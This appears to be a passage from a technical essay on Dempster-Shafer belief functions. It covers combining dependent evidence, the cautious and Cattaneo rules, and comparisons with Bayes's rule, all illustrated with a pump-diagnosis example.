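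Real cases of dependence are harder to spot than a copied log entry. Daniel describes a physician who takes two X-rays in the same session because the first may not be sharp enough. The second X-ray mostly repeats the first, though it looks like new evidence. Likewise, an inspector who glances at the sensor's display before listening to the pump mostly repeats the sensor's reading.

### How far dependence can move the answer

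Suppose two sources each support M to degree 0.6, and we know nothing about how their failures are related. M follows unless both sources are untrustworthy, so if the probability of that is q, the combined support is 1 − q. Each source is untrustworthy with probability 0.4, so q can be anything from 0 to 0.4.

| How the sources fail | Both trustworthy | Exactly one trustworthy | Neither (q) | Support for M |
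|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always together | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Independently | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Never together | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

Dempster's rule gives 0.84 because it sets q to 0.4 × 0.4. In general, two agreeing reports of degrees s₁ and s₂ can justify any combined support from the larger of s₁ and s₂ up to s₁ + s₂, capped at 1. For the pump's sensor and inspector, the range is 0.6 to 1.

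The correlation r between the two sources' failures determines their combined support. For two reports that each give 0.6 support to the same diagnosis, the combined support is 0.84 − 0.24r. In *Combining Bodies of Dependent Information*, Hummel and Manevitz (1987) proposed an early model with a parameter for the degree of dependence. It uses a variation on Dempster-Shafer theory in which simple statistics describe the opinions of sets of experts.

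Cattaneo, in *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources*, treats all these possibilities as one family. A combination may use any joint probabilities that agree with the separate reports, and Dempster's rule is the member that multiplies. For conflicting reports, the free quantity is the probability c that both sources are trustworthy, which the contradiction then rules out. With the sensor's 0.6 for M and the self-test's 0.7 for W, c lies between 0.3 and 0.6, and

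Bel(M) = (0.6 − c)/(1 − c)

Bel(W) = (0.7 − c)/(1 − c)

The belief in M can therefore range from 0 to 0.429, and the belief in W from 0.25 to 0.571. W has the higher belief in every case, so with just one report on each side, dependence cannot change which answer leads.

Sometimes dependence hardly matters. In Shafer's example from *Probability Judgement in Artificial Intelligence* (2013), Fred, who is truthful with probability 0.8, says the streets are slippery. A thermometer that works with probability 0.99 shows a temperature at which no ice could form in the traffic. They can't both be right, so if we treat them as independent, we remove that case, which has probability 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792. The belief in "not slippery" is then 0.952. If the thermometer breaks only when Fred is untruthful, the belief is 0.950. If the two never fail together, it is 0.952 again. The results are close because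 the thermometer is so reliable that Fred is almost certainly the one at fault, whatever the connection between them.

### Two sensors on one power supply

Suppose the two sources are vibration sensors on the same power supply. The supply is sound with probability 0.75. When it is sound, each sensor is trustworthy with probability 0.8, and the sensors' own faults are independent. When the supply is faulty, neither reading is informative. Each sensor alone supports M to degree 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, so its mass function is the same as the original sensor's.

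Both sensors show a fault. That establishes a malfunction if the supply is sound and at least one sensor is trustworthy, so the correct support is

0.75 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.75 × 0.96 = 0.72

Dempster's rule gives 0.84 because it puts the chance that neither sensor is trustworthy at 0.16, when it is really 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.28. The error grows with every sensor on the same supply:

| Sensors showing a fault | Dempster's rule on the separate readings | Correct support |
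|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.936 | 0.744 |
| 4 | 0.974 | 0.749 |

No number of sensors can raise the correct support above 0.75, the probability that the supply is sound.

In Shafer (2016), in *The problem of dependent evidence*, the remedy for such cases is to keep Dempster's rule and change what goes into it. As Shenoy summarises the argument, one should sort out what two pieces of evidence have in common by describing them in finer detail. Here that means a larger frame, which records the state of the supply as well as the state of the pump. The evidence then consists of three items:

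- The supply is sound (0.75) or unsound (0.25).
- If the supply is sound, the pump is malfunctioning (0.8 from the first sensor, with 0.2 uncommitted).
- If the supply is sound, the pump is malfunctioning (0.8 from the second sensor, with 0.2 uncommitted).

The errors in these three items are unrelated, so Dempster's rule applies. Together, the two sensors give 0.96 to the conditional statement. Combining that with the 0.75 for a sound supply gives 0.72 to M, and the remaining 0.28 supports neither diagnosis.

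The larger frame is also useful when the sensors contradict each other. If one shows a fault and the other shows normal vibration, the readings support both "if the supply is sound, the pump is malfunctioning" and "if the supply is sound, the pump is working". Both can be true only if the supply is unsound, so the contradiction is evidence against the supply. The probability that it is unsound rises from 0.25 to 0.48, and an engineer using the larger frame would check the wiring first. Each diagnosis gets a belief of only 0.231, with 0.538 uncommitted, whereas Dempster's rule on the separate readings gives 0.375 to each and leaves 0.25 uncommitted.

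Shenoy (2025), in *Graphical Belief Function Models*, applies the same approach to a ship's captain who wants to know how late the ship will arrive. A forecast of bad weather can delay departure, and the weather itself can slow the voyage. Maintenance in port may delay departure by a day but makes repairs at sea less likely. Separate estimates of the departure and voyage delays would therefore use some of the same evidence. The model includes weather and maintenance as separate variables, so the evidence about each is counted only once.

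This approach requires more knowledge than the separate degrees of support contain. Suppose an engineer knows that each sensor is trustworthy 60% of the time but not how much of the risk comes from the supply. If the supply is sound with probability a, each sensor must be trustworthy with probability 0.6/a when it is, and the combined support is

a × (1 − (1 − 0.6/a)²) = 1.2 − 0.36/a

The support ranges from 0.6, when only the supply can fail, to 0.84, when the supply never fails. Even a rough estimate of *a* narrows this range. If *a* is between 0.7 and 0.8, the support is between 0.69 and 0.75.

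### The cautious rule

Often nobody can describe the connection between two sources even roughly, as with two experts who share part of their training. Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions Induced by Non Distinct Bodies*, proposes the "cautious rule" for this situation. Its main requirement is that combining a report with itself should change nothing. For two answers, it has three steps:

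1. Split each mass function into a simple support function for M and one for W.
2. For each answer, keep the stronger of the two supports and drop the weaker.
3. Combine the two supports that remain by Dempster's rule.

Suppose we combine the self-test with the report of the inspector who heard a grinding noise but saw a normal flow rate. The inspector's masses, (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), split into a support of 0.625 for M and 0.4 for W. The self-test supports only W, to degree 0.7. The cautious rule keeps 0.625 for M and 0.7 for W, which combine to the masses (0.467, 0.333, 0.2). It leaves out the inspector's 0.4 for W because that support may come from the same normal flow that the self-test measured. Dempster's rule would include it and give (0.631, 0.231, 0.138).

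Dempster's rule adds the two sources' weights of evidence for each answer, while the cautious rule takes the larger weight. *Introduction to belief functions* (Denœux, 2019) presents the cautious rule this way and derives it from a principle of least commitment. If both sources are reliable, the result should contain at least as much evidence for each answer as either source provides, and the larger weight is the smallest that meets this requirement.

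The rule therefore keeps a repeated reading of 0.6 at 0.6, however many copies arrive. It avoids double counting because agreeing reports never strengthen each other, even when they are independent. Two independent readings of 0.6 should combine to 0.84, but under this rule two or even twenty of them still give 0.6.

Keeping the stronger support for each diagnosis works better when two people share one item of evidence and each also has another of their own. Suppose one engineer combines the sensor report with the inspector's, and another combines the same sensor report with the self-test. The first has support of 0.8 for M and 0 for W, and the second has 0.6 for M and 0.7 for W. Keeping the stronger of each gives 0.8 for M and 0.7 for W. The belief in M is then 0.545, the same result as combining each of the three original reports once. Dempster's rule would count the sensor twice and give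 0.775.

This works perfectly because the two private items support different answers. If the second engineer had instead consulted another independent inspector, both engineers would have a support of 0.8 for M. The correct combination of one sensor and two inspectors is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.9, but the cautious rule gives 0.8 and Dempster's rule gives 0.96. Denœux proves that, in general, the cautious rule counts the shared evidence once and then combines the private parts cautiously.

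The cautious rule's name is misleading in two ways. When one report supports M and the other supports W, there is no weaker support to drop, so the rule gives the same result as Dempster's and in effect still assumes independence. On larger frames, it can commit more mass than Dempster's rule. In an example that Pichon suggested to Denœux, the frame has five answers and two sources each leave 0.2 of their mass uncommitted. Dempster's rule leaves 0.04 uncommitted, while the cautious rule leaves only 0.022. This happens because neither mass function splits into ordinary simple supports.

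Denœux also offers a family of rules with a setting that runs from 0, which gives the cautious rule, to 1, which gives multiplication. With a setting of 0.01, two agreeing reports of 0.6 give a support of 0.73, close to the correct 0.72 for the shared supply. But the reports don't provide a way to choose 0.01. Denœux suggests learning the setting from cases where an expert has supplied the right answer. In a small illustration with one such case and some added noise, the method estimated a setting of 0.33 when the true one was 0.5.

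### Cattaneo's rule

Cattaneo uses a different rule to choose from the family of joint probabilities. Cattaneo picks the one that makes the conflict as small as the separate reports allow. If several do this equally well, Cattaneo takes the least specific, which with two answers is the one that leaves the most mass uncommitted. Cattaneo's reason is that conflict forces us to give up beliefs, and we should not give up more than we must.

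Two agreeing reports never conflict, so only the second criterion matters, and two reports of 0.6 combine to give 0.6. For opposing reports, the smallest possible conflict is the amount by which one source's belief in an answer exceeds the other's plausibility for it. For the sensor and the self-test, this is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and the rule gives 0.429 to M and 0.571 to W. If the reports were 0.3 for M and 0.5 for W, the conflict could be 0, and both beliefs would stay the same.

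These choices make opposite assumptions about the same sources. When two sources agree, the rule treats them as failing together as often as possible. When they disagree strongly, it treats them as never failing together. The sensors on the shared power supply show how much this matters:

| Method | Both show a fault: support for M | One shows a fault, the other does not: M, W, uncommitted |
|---|---|---|
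| Model that includes the supply | 0.72 | 0.231, 0.231, 0.538 |
| Dempster's rule | 0.84 | 0.375, 0.375, 0.25 |
| Cautious rule | 0.6 | 0.375, 0.375, 0.25 |
| Cattaneo's rule | 0.6 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

In the second case, Cattaneo's rule is further from the correct answer than Dempster's. A shared cause of failure makes it more likely that neither source is trustworthy, but minimising the conflict amounts to assuming that at least one always is.

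Cattaneo's rule also depends on the order of the reports. The belief in M is 0.429 if we combine two copies of the sensor's reading and then add the self-test, but 0.517 if we add the second copy last, which puts M ahead of W. Cattaneo proves that no rule in this family can both ignore repetition and be independent of the order, and recommends combining all the reports at once, which gives 0.429 here.

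This happens because the self-test has already reduced our trust in the sensor by the time the copy arrives, but the copy still enters with its original 0.6. The cautious rule avoids the problem because it works from the underlying supports, which already include the sensor's 0.6. However, it needs some uncommitted mass. Cattaneo's rule does not, so it can combine reports from two technicians who both mean that 40% of such pumps are faulty. The result stays at 40%, whereas Dempster's rule lowers it to 31%.

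### What counts as distinct evidence

Many authors describe evidence that Dempster's rule may combine as "distinct" rather than "independent." In 1967 Dempster admitted that the real-world meaning of independence was hard to describe. He gave separate samples from a population as a clear example of independent sources, and the opinions of people with "overlapping experiences" as a clear example of dependent ones.

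Shenoy restates Dempster's formal definition, in which two belief functions are distinct if the underlying questions their probabilities come from, such as whether each sensor is trustworthy, are independent. Shenoy points out that people often write down a mass function without any such question in mind, so they cannot apply the definition. He suggests asking instead whether combining the two functions would count any uncertain knowledge twice.

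Shenoy's numerical example has two quantities that are always equal, each of which is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. Multiplying the two distributions as if they were distinct gives a probability of 0.32 that the quantities differ, which is impossible. In a network of related questions, his test becomes a set of independence conditions. For example, the two sensors' failures must be unrelated once we know the state of the power supply. Like Shafer, he would rather model the dependence than modify the rule, because having several modified rules would require another rule for choosing among them.

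Comparing mass functions does not show whether their sources are dependent. Smets made this point about distinctness in general, and Daniel illustrates it with three sources on the weather in Brest on 1 April 1910: a forecast from the day before, a postcard and a newspaper photograph. If all three indicate sunshine, their mass functions may be identical, but the sources are no more dependent than if they had disagreed. Daniel reports that an anonymous reviewer rejected applying Dempster's rule to two belief functions just because their values were the same.

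Daniel also claims that several sensors measuring one characteristic of a product are "fully dependent", even if they measure it separately, because they all repeat a single argument. This conflicts with treating the pump's sensors as independent when their faults are unrelated. Which view is right depends on the source of the uncertainty. If a sensor's 0.6 is the chance that the instrument works, a second instrument protects against a fault in the first, and 0.84 is correct. Daniel's view fits better if the instrument is nearly perfect and the doubt is mostly about whether strong vibration means a malfunction.

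Suppose each sensor works with probability 0.9, and strong vibration establishes a malfunction with probability 2/3. One sensor gives support of 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 for a malfunction. Two sensors give 0.99 × 2/3 = 0.66, and adding more can never raise it above 2/3. The step from vibration to malfunction plays the same role as the shared power supply. Daniel is nearly right about these sensors and wrong about the others, although the mass functions are the same.

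### Testing for dependence

Any two useful sensors will have correlated reports because both respond to the state of the pump, so checking past reports for correlation can't show whether the sources are independent in the sense we need. *Mathematical Theory of Evidence Versus Evidence* (2018) criticizes the theory on this basis. If we read belief functions as frequencies in a population, two that are statistically independent cannot both be informative. This is a good reason to look for independence in the sources' errors rather than in their readings.

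In *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* (2010), Shafer describes independence as a judgement, made before we have any joint probabilities, that learning about one source would not help anyone beat the betting odds on the other. The sensors on the shared supply fail this test. If we learn that the first was trustworthy, the supply must be sound, and the probability that the second is trustworthy rises from 0.6 to 0.8. If we learn that the first was untrustworthy, it falls to 0.3.

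With a service record, an engineer can test the judgement on pumps that someone has opened, so that their true state is known. Suppose an untrustworthy sensor shows either answer at random. The two explanations then predict different patterns of error:

| | Both sensors right | One right, one wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated failures | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Shared power supply | 67% | 26% | 7% |

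Each sensor is right 80% of the time in both rows, so the dependence cannot be detected from their separate accuracy figures. It can be detected from how often both are wrong, but only with enough data. Among 100 opened pumps, the expected numbers of double errors are 4 and 7, a difference that could easily be luck. Among 1,000 they are 40 and 70, a difference that is very unlikely to be luck. The same record gives the missing quantity, the probability that neither sensor is trustworthy. Two guessing sensors are both wrong a quarter of the time, so a double-error rate of 7% implies that this probability is 28%, and the support for M when the sensors agree is 0.72.

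The estimate depends on the assumption about guessing. If a power failure makes both sensors show a fault, they will be wrong together far more often on working pumps and never on malfunctioning ones, so the engineer should count the two kinds of pump separately. One-off sources like the inspector and the self-test's programmer usually have no record. Daniel's advice is then the most practical, which is to explain why the sources are independent rather than merely state that they are. Trying to write the explanation often uncovers a shared display, supply or training course.

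### An experiment with correlated measurements

Denœux tested the cautious rule on a simulated problem with two classes. Every case had ten measurements, each with a mean of 0 in the first class and 1 in the second. Nine of them had a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 with one another, and the tenth was independent of the rest. For each correlation, Denœux simulated 5,000 cases from each class, turned each measurement into a mass function and combined the ten.

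The rules were compared by how many cases from the second class each identified at every false-alarm rate. The unnormalised version of Dempster's rule did best when the measurements were uncorrelated, while the cautious rule did better at correlations of 0.5 and 0.9. The intermediate rule, with its setting at 0.01, came between them each time.

Multiplying the evidence with Dempster's rule does badly here because it counts the nine correlated measurements as nine independent ones, so they overwhelm the tenth. With a correlation of 0.9, the nine carry only as much information about the class as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.9) = 1.1 independent measurements, so the tenth is nearly as informative as all of them together. With a correlation of 0.5, they carry as much information as 1.8 independent measurements.

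The experiment measures how well each rule separates the two classes, but not how far the beliefs were too high. A rule can rank every case correctly and still give 0.99 where 0.8 would be correct, which would matter to an engineer weighing the cost of a repair. Denœux also compared only rules that ignore the correlations. The correlations were known exactly in this simulation, so a method that used them could have weighted each measurement properly, as the model with the power supply did for the two sensors.

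## Base rates, Bayes's rule and the decision to repair

Degrees of support leave out how common malfunctions are, and an engineer deciding whether to repair a pump usually needs to know that too. Suppose 1% of pumps are malfunctioning, and an inspector's report supports M to degree 0.9. The fault rate is an ordinary probability, so its mass function is (0.99, 0.01, 0) in the order W, M, uncommitted. Combining it with the report by Dempster's rule gives these products:

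| | Report: M (0.9) | Report: {W, M} (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Fault rate: W (0.99)** | contradiction: 0.891 | W: 0.099 |
| **Fault rate: M (0.01)** | M: 0.009 | M: 0.001 |

The surviving products total 0.109, so the belief in a malfunction is 0.010/0.109 = 0.092. The report alone gives a belief of 0.9.

In general, let p be the prior probability of a malfunction, meaning its probability before the report, and let s be the report's support for M. The surviving products are p for M and (1 − p)(1 − s) for W, so

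new odds of M = p/(1 − p) × 1/(1 − s)

Support of 0.9 multiplies the odds by 10, from 1:99 to 10:99. This combination meets Shafer's conditions because only one of the two mass functions comes from a frequency of malfunctions.

The 0.9 describes the inspector's report. The share of such pumps that turn out to be faulty is 0.092, so anyone who took the 0.9 for that share would overestimate it by a factor of about ten. Lemmer (2013) points out more generally that even when belief functions come from accurate samples of a population, the beliefs and plausibilities calculated from them are not frequency ratios.

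### What an untrustworthy source would have reported

Bayes's rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, LR, so Dempster's rule matches it only if LR = 1/(1 − s). To see when this holds, suppose a source is trustworthy with probability s, and when it is untrustworthy, it reports a fault with probability g whatever the state of the pump. Then

LR = (s + (1 − s)g)/((1 − s)g) = 1 + s/((1 − s)g)

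This equals 1/(1 − s) only when g is 1. Dempster's rule therefore treats an untrustworthy source as one that would have reported a malfunction anyway, like a gauge whose needle has stuck in the red. For the vibration sensor, with its support of 0.6, the assumption matters a good deal:

| Behaviour of an untrustworthy sensor | g | Likelihood ratio | Probability of M with a 5% fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
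| Always shows a fault | 1 | 2.5 | 0.12 |
| Shows either answer at random | 0.5 | 4 | 0.17 |
| Rarely shows a fault | 0.1 | 16 | 0.46 |

The stuck needle gives the smallest likelihood ratio possible for a source of this reliability. In this model, using Dempster's rule to combine a single report with a fault rate therefore never overstates the evidence, but it can badly understate it.

When reports conflict, Dempster's rule understates the evidence on both sides, so the combined ratio can be too high or too low. For the three original pump reports, the rule gives a ratio of 1.5 in favour of M. If all three sources give random answers when they are untrustworthy, the ratios are 4 for the sensor, 3 for the inspector and 1/5.67 for the self-test, and their product is 2.12.

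### Do likelihoods do the same job?

Pearl argues that belief functions become unnecessary once there is a prior. Combining a prior with any mass function multiplies each answer's prior probability by its plausibility and then rescales, so nothing else about the mass function affects the result. The three pump reports together have the same plausibility ratio, 1.5, as a single report that supports M to degree one third, so with a fault rate of 5% both give a probability of 0.073. The result no longer distinguishes conflicting evidence from thin evidence, although that distinction is a main attraction of the theory. Since multiplying likelihoods gives the same answer with less work, Pearl asks what the extra structure is for.

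Pearl does suggest one use for belief functions: they could translate people's statements into likelihoods, which Bayes's rule would then use to update the listener's probability. Someone who says "I think it's faulty, but I'm only 20% sure" expects the listener to become more confident of a fault, even if the listener already considered a fault more than 20% probable. A belief function naturally represents this remark as a support of 0.2, which the formula 1/(1 − s) converts into a likelihood ratio of 1.25. In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl was disappointed that none of the discussants explained what this translation loses. Shafer comments only that Pearl was starting to rediscover Shafer's 1976 proposal to use likelihoods as the scale for weights of evidence.

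Shafer's main defence is that there may be no prior to combine. He accuses Pearl of talking about the probability of something without first asking whether it has one. Pearl answers that people complete their models all the time. We don't doubt that an object has a mass just because we failed to measure it, and he thinks we should treat a missing probability the same way. The analogy is weak for a prototype pump. Repeated weighings of an object would agree, but two sensible engineers could choose different reference classes for the pump and have no way to settle which is right.

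But an engineer who has no fault rate can still report the likelihood ratio and leave the prior to someone else, so a missing prior is not by itself a reason to prefer belief functions to likelihoods. The difficulty with likelihoods is that they require the probability of each report in each state of the pump. For Betty, this means knowing how often she would claim that a tree had fallen on a car when she is unreliable. Belief functions are most useful for sources like her, and for an engineer who wants to know how much evidence there is before making any decision. Pearl's argument is stronger when the sources have known error rates, because likelihoods use those rates directly.

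### When the two rules agree

Xu, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Make evidence theory probabilistic again*, argue that Dempster's rule extends Bayes's. They prove that the two rules give the same answer if the prior enters once, as the first mass function, and every later observation enters as "normalised likelihoods", which are its probabilities under each hypothesis rescaled to add up to 1. In their example, 10% of people in an area have Covid-19, and a rapid test is positive for 90% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people. For a positive result, the likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.2 rescale to 0.818 and 0.182. Dempster's rule then gives

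0.1 × 0.818/(0.1 × 0.818 + 0.9 × 0.182) = 0.333

Bayes's rule gives 0.09/0.27, which is also 0.333.

Xu and colleagues were answering a 2013 paper in which Dezert, Tchamova, Han and Tacnet claimed that the rules agree only when the prior is uniform. Dezert and colleagues combined posteriors, which are probabilities that already include the prior. In their example, a hypothesis has a prior of 0.2, and three independent observations taken separately give posteriors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. Multiplying the posteriors directly counts the low prior three times and gives 0.03/(0.03 + 0.18) = 0.14. Xu and colleagues divide the prior out of each posterior, include it once, and get 0.727 by either rule. The two technicians who were each 40% sure of a fault would need the same correction if their percentages already included the fault rate.

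The theorem is correct but modest, because when every mass is on a single answer, Dempster's rule multiplies and rescales the masses just as Bayes's rule does. Representations other than normalised likelihoods also work. For example, a simple support function of degree 0.778 for infection has the same plausibility ratio of 4.5, and combining it with the prior again gives 0.333. Yen (1986) had proposed a similar remedy for expert systems, applying Dempster's rule to changes in belief instead of absolute beliefs.

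Walley (1987) was much more negative about Dempster's rule, concluding in *Belief Function Representations of Statistical Evidence* that it is not generally suitable for combining independent observations, or for combining prior beliefs with observations. For a finite set of hypotheses, he worked out which belief functions allow the rule to combine independent observations, and which make it agree with Bayes's rule. The conditions determine these functions except for a scale parameter and a way of partitioning the hypotheses, both of which are arbitrary.

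The formula s = 1 − 1/LR is a natural choice, but it can give two different belief functions for the same data. Suppose one test has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of M and an independent test has a ratio of 4 in favour of W. Their combined ratio is 1, so applying the formula to both results at once gives no support to either answer. Applying it to each test separately gives a support of 0.75 on each side, which Dempster's rule combines to (0.43, 0.43, 0.14). Both belief functions have a plausibility ratio of 1, so adding a prior removes the difference. Shafer points out that with many observations, either procedure concentrates belief on the correct hypothesis.

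### Many readings of one pump

Wang (2013), in *A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, which dates from 1994, argues that the theory is inconsistent even on two answers. Wang considers a long series of independent outcomes, each of which supports either a hypothesis or its negation, and attributes four claims to the theory:

1. The chance of the hypothesis is the long-run proportion of outcomes that support it.
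2. With unlimited evidence, belief equals that chance.
3. Weights of evidence add.
4. Dempster's rule is the correct way to combine evidence.

Suppose 60% of the outcomes support M, and each outcome gives a support of 0.1 to the diagnosis it favors. Bel(M) is 0.37 after 10 outcomes, 0.89 after 100 and almost exactly 1 after 1,000, so it approaches 1 rather than 0.6. If the total weight for M grows faster than the total weight for W, belief in M tends to 1. If it grows more slowly, belief in M tends to 0, and if the two weights stay equal, it tends to 0.5.

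Wang considers dropping each claim in turn. He finds it more plausible to drop the second than to redefine chance or change how weights combine, but he objects that the theory would then be only loosely connected to probability. Chances of 0.51 and 0.99 would both end up as a belief of 1.

Dropping the second claim does little harm in diagnosis. Suppose a sensor shows a fault in 60% of its readings of one pump but would show a fault in only 40% of its readings of a working pump. A thousand such readings make a malfunction practically certain, not 60% likely, and Bayes's rule gives the same result. But Wang's argument is a valid objection to estimating a batch's fault rate by combining reports on the frame {W, M}. That estimate requires a frame that lists the possible fault rates, which Wang finds unappealing because someone must choose the list in advance.

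Durham, Smolka and Valtorta (1992), in *Statistical Consistency With Dempster's Rule on Diagnostic Trees Having Uncertain Performance Parameters*, treat the same convergence as a minimum requirement. They call a method statistically consistent if repeated independent readings eventually identify the true state of a system. Let r be the probability that a sensor shows "working" on a working pump, and d the probability that it shows a fault on a malfunctioning one. Each "working" reading adds a weight of evidence a for W, and each fault reading adds a weight b for M. On a working pump, the weight for W grows faster if ra > (1 − r)b. On a malfunctioning pump, the weight for M grows faster if db > (1 − d)a. Together these conditions require

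(1 − d)/d < b/a < r/(1 − r)

Weights that satisfy this condition exist if and only if r + d > 1. Equal weights work whenever r and d are both above 0.5.

Equal weights can fail when a sensor misses most faults. Suppose r is 0.95 and d is 0.3. A malfunctioning pump then produces, on average, seven "working" readings for every three fault readings, and with equal weights the belief that it works approaches 1. For belief to converge on the correct diagnosis whether or not the pump works, a fault reading must have between 2.33 and 19 times the weight of a "working" reading. Weights calculated from the sensor's error rates are 1.79 and 0.31, a ratio of 5.9, which is within this range.

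Durham and colleagues extend the result to systems made of parts. Their example is the valve system of a feedwater pump in a nuclear reactor, which works only if its entrance and throttle valves both work. The system and the two valves each have their own sensor, and four of the eight possible combinations of readings are contradictory. They prove, working up from the smallest subsystems, that if the readings for each part would eventually identify its state, then combining all the readings identifies the state of every part.

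One of their practical suggestions, grouping sensors in series, does not always work. They state that grouping enough sensors raises both r and d above 0.5, given any positive lower bounds on the two. But a sensor that shows a fault 60% of the time whatever the state of the pump has r = 0.4 and d = 0.6. It gives no information about the pump, and neither does any group of such sensors.

The main result is a mathematical proof, not a trial on real equipment. It assumes an unlimited number of independent readings, so it does not apply to sensors that keep repeating the same error, and it does not show how many readings are enough. With a fault rate of 1%, it takes six fault readings with a support of 0.6 each to raise the probability of a malfunction above 0.65, whereas Bel(M) passes 0.65 after two if the fault rate is left out.

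### A comparison on one diagnosis

*Reasoning under uncertainty for knowledge-based fault diagnosis* (Verbert, De Schutter and Babuška, 2015) applies both methods to one small problem. A system is in state f1 or f2, and two measured features help to tell which. The first feature can be a, b, c or d. It is b with probability 0.85 under f1, while under f2 it is c with probability 0.95 and d with probability 0.05. The second feature is always y under f1, and is z with probability 0.7 under f2. The measurements are also uncertain. One source gives d a probability of 0.3, another establishes that the first feature is c or d, and a third gives z a probability of 0.8.

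| Evidence | Bayesian probability of f2 | Dempster-Shafer masses (f1, f2, uncommitted) |
|---|---|---|
| First feature | 0.5 | (0.07, 0.79, 0.14) |
| Both features | 1 | (0.01, 0.96, 0.03) |

Both methods choose f2. Their results differ widely after the first feature, mostly because Verbert and colleagues treated an uncertain value as certain in the Bayesian analysis. They filled in missing probabilities by treating the unknown values equally, which gave d a probability of 0.5625 and c a probability of 0.4375. They then took d as certain, on the grounds that Bayes's rule needs a definite value. With the gaps filled, d is equally probable under f1 and f2, so the feature no longer helped to distinguish them. A Bayesian could instead average over the two values, which gives f2 a probability of 0.4375 × 0.95 + 0.5625 × 0.5 = 0.70. They also treated an 80% reading of z as certain, which led to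 the final probability of 1.

Verbert and colleagues consider Bayesian networks better suited to reasoning about causes and faster to compute, and Dempster-Shafer networks better suited to incomplete information, but they don't judge either better overall. Their example has no known correct answer, so it can't show which method diagnoses more accurately. Testing that would require a set of machines with confirmed faults.

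### Whether to repair the pump

Suppose a repair costs $650 and leaving a malfunctioning pump in service costs $1,000. Repairing is then worthwhile if the probability of a malfunction is above 0.65. The three original reports give Bel(M) = 0.545 and Pl(M) = 0.682. If the engineer treats these as limits on the probability, the expected cost of leaving the pump alone is between $545 and $682. This range includes $650, so it doesn't determine whether to repair the pump.

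Another independent report could settle the decision. It would raise Bel(M) above 0.65 if it supported M to degree 0.31 or more, and lower Pl(M) below 0.65 if it supported W to degree 0.10 or more.

If no more evidence is available, Smets would convert the masses to betting probabilities by dividing the uncommitted mass equally between the answers. The probability of M becomes 0.545 + 0.136/2 = 0.614, so the expected cost of leaving the pump alone is $614, and the engineer does not repair it.

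This conversion brings back the problem of equal treatment that the uncommitted mass was supposed to avoid. If the engineer lists four kinds of malfunction separately, four fifths of the 0.136 goes to malfunctions instead of half. The probability of a malfunction rises to 0.655, and the engineer repairs the pump, although the evidence is the same. Dividing the mass only between W and M, on the grounds that only they matter to this decision, is a sensible convention, but it fails when different faults need different repairs.

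Shafer rejects such conversions altogether, writing that "we should not pretend to knowledge or evidence we do not have" just to make decisions look tidier. But the engineer can't avoid a decision, because leaving the pump alone is also one. Ruspini and colleagues, whom Shafer supports on this point, would report the range of expected values rather than a single number. Pearl doubts that such a range means anything, because nobody has satisfactorily interpreted the interval between belief and plausibility as a range of probabilities.

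Pearl's doubt is justified. Xu and colleagues combine the masses (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), written here in the order W, M, uncommitted, and get a belief of 0.897 and a plausibility of 0.923 for M. If each source's uncommitted mass had gone to M before the combination, the result would have been 0.973, which is outside the supposed limits. A fault rate can move the pump's probability much further:

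| Fault rate before the reports | Probability of M if untrustworthy sources would have given the same reports anyway | Probability of M if untrustworthy sources guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.021 |
| 5% | 0.073 | 0.100 |
| 50% | 0.600 | 0.679 |
| 60% | 0.692 | 0.761 |

With a fault rate of 5%, the expected cost of leaving the pump alone is at most about $100, so a $650 repair is not worthwhile. With an even prior, the decision depends on how sources behave when they are untrustworthy, because 0.600 is below the threshold and 0.679 is above it.

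An engineer with no reliable fault rate can instead calculate the lowest prior probability of a malfunction that would justify the repair. This is 0.55 if untrustworthy sources would have given the same reports anyway, and 0.47 if they guess. The engineer then only has to judge whether a malfunction was more or less likely than about one half before the reports came in. For most pumps this is easy, even when nobody could defend an exact prior. This weakens Shafer's defence, because a decision rarely needs the precise probability that he says is missing.

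### The spoiled sandwich

Pearl also objects to acting on degrees of belief because they can break what he calls the sandwich principle. If you would believe something to degree 0.7 after learning that B is true, and to degree 0.9 after learning that B is false, your belief now should be between 0.7 and 0.9. He uses an example to show that belief functions violate this principle.

Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and promises Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter has no idea, so he tosses a fair coin and guesses ham for heads and turkey for tails. Paul reasons that he has a 50% chance of winning whatever the filling is. The belief function instead gives winning a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, because heads wins only if the filling is ham and tails only if it is turkey, so neither result of the toss proves that Paul wins. If Mary then tells him the filling, his belief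 in winning rises to 0.5 whichever she names, because one of the two results would now prove that he wins.

Someone who valued the promise at $1,000 times the belief in winning would give it away for nothing before hearing what the filling is, and pay up to $500 to get it back afterwards. Belief jumps because it measures the probability of proof, and knowing the filling makes a proof possible. Normalisation plays no part, because none of the evidence conflicts.

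A pump can produce the same effect. Suppose nobody knows whether its controller is version A or version B. The pump malfunctions if its switch setting doesn't match the version, and a fitter chose the setting by tossing a coin. Bel(M) is 0, but it becomes 0.5 once someone reads the version label, whichever version it shows. An engineer who repairs pumps whenever Bel(M) is above 0.4 would leave this one alone before reading the label and repair it afterwards, even though either version would lead to the same decision. This violates what the statistician L. J. Savage called the sure-thing principle. If you would choose the same action after every possible result of a test, you should choose it without running the test.

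Paul's reasoning relies on the coin being independent of the filling, and a belief function cannot represent this together with complete ignorance about the filling. If heads, tails, winning and losing each have a belief of 0.5, all the mass must lie on sets that determine both the toss and whether Paul wins. Together these determine the filling, so the beliefs in ham and turkey must add up to 1, but complete ignorance requires both to be 0.

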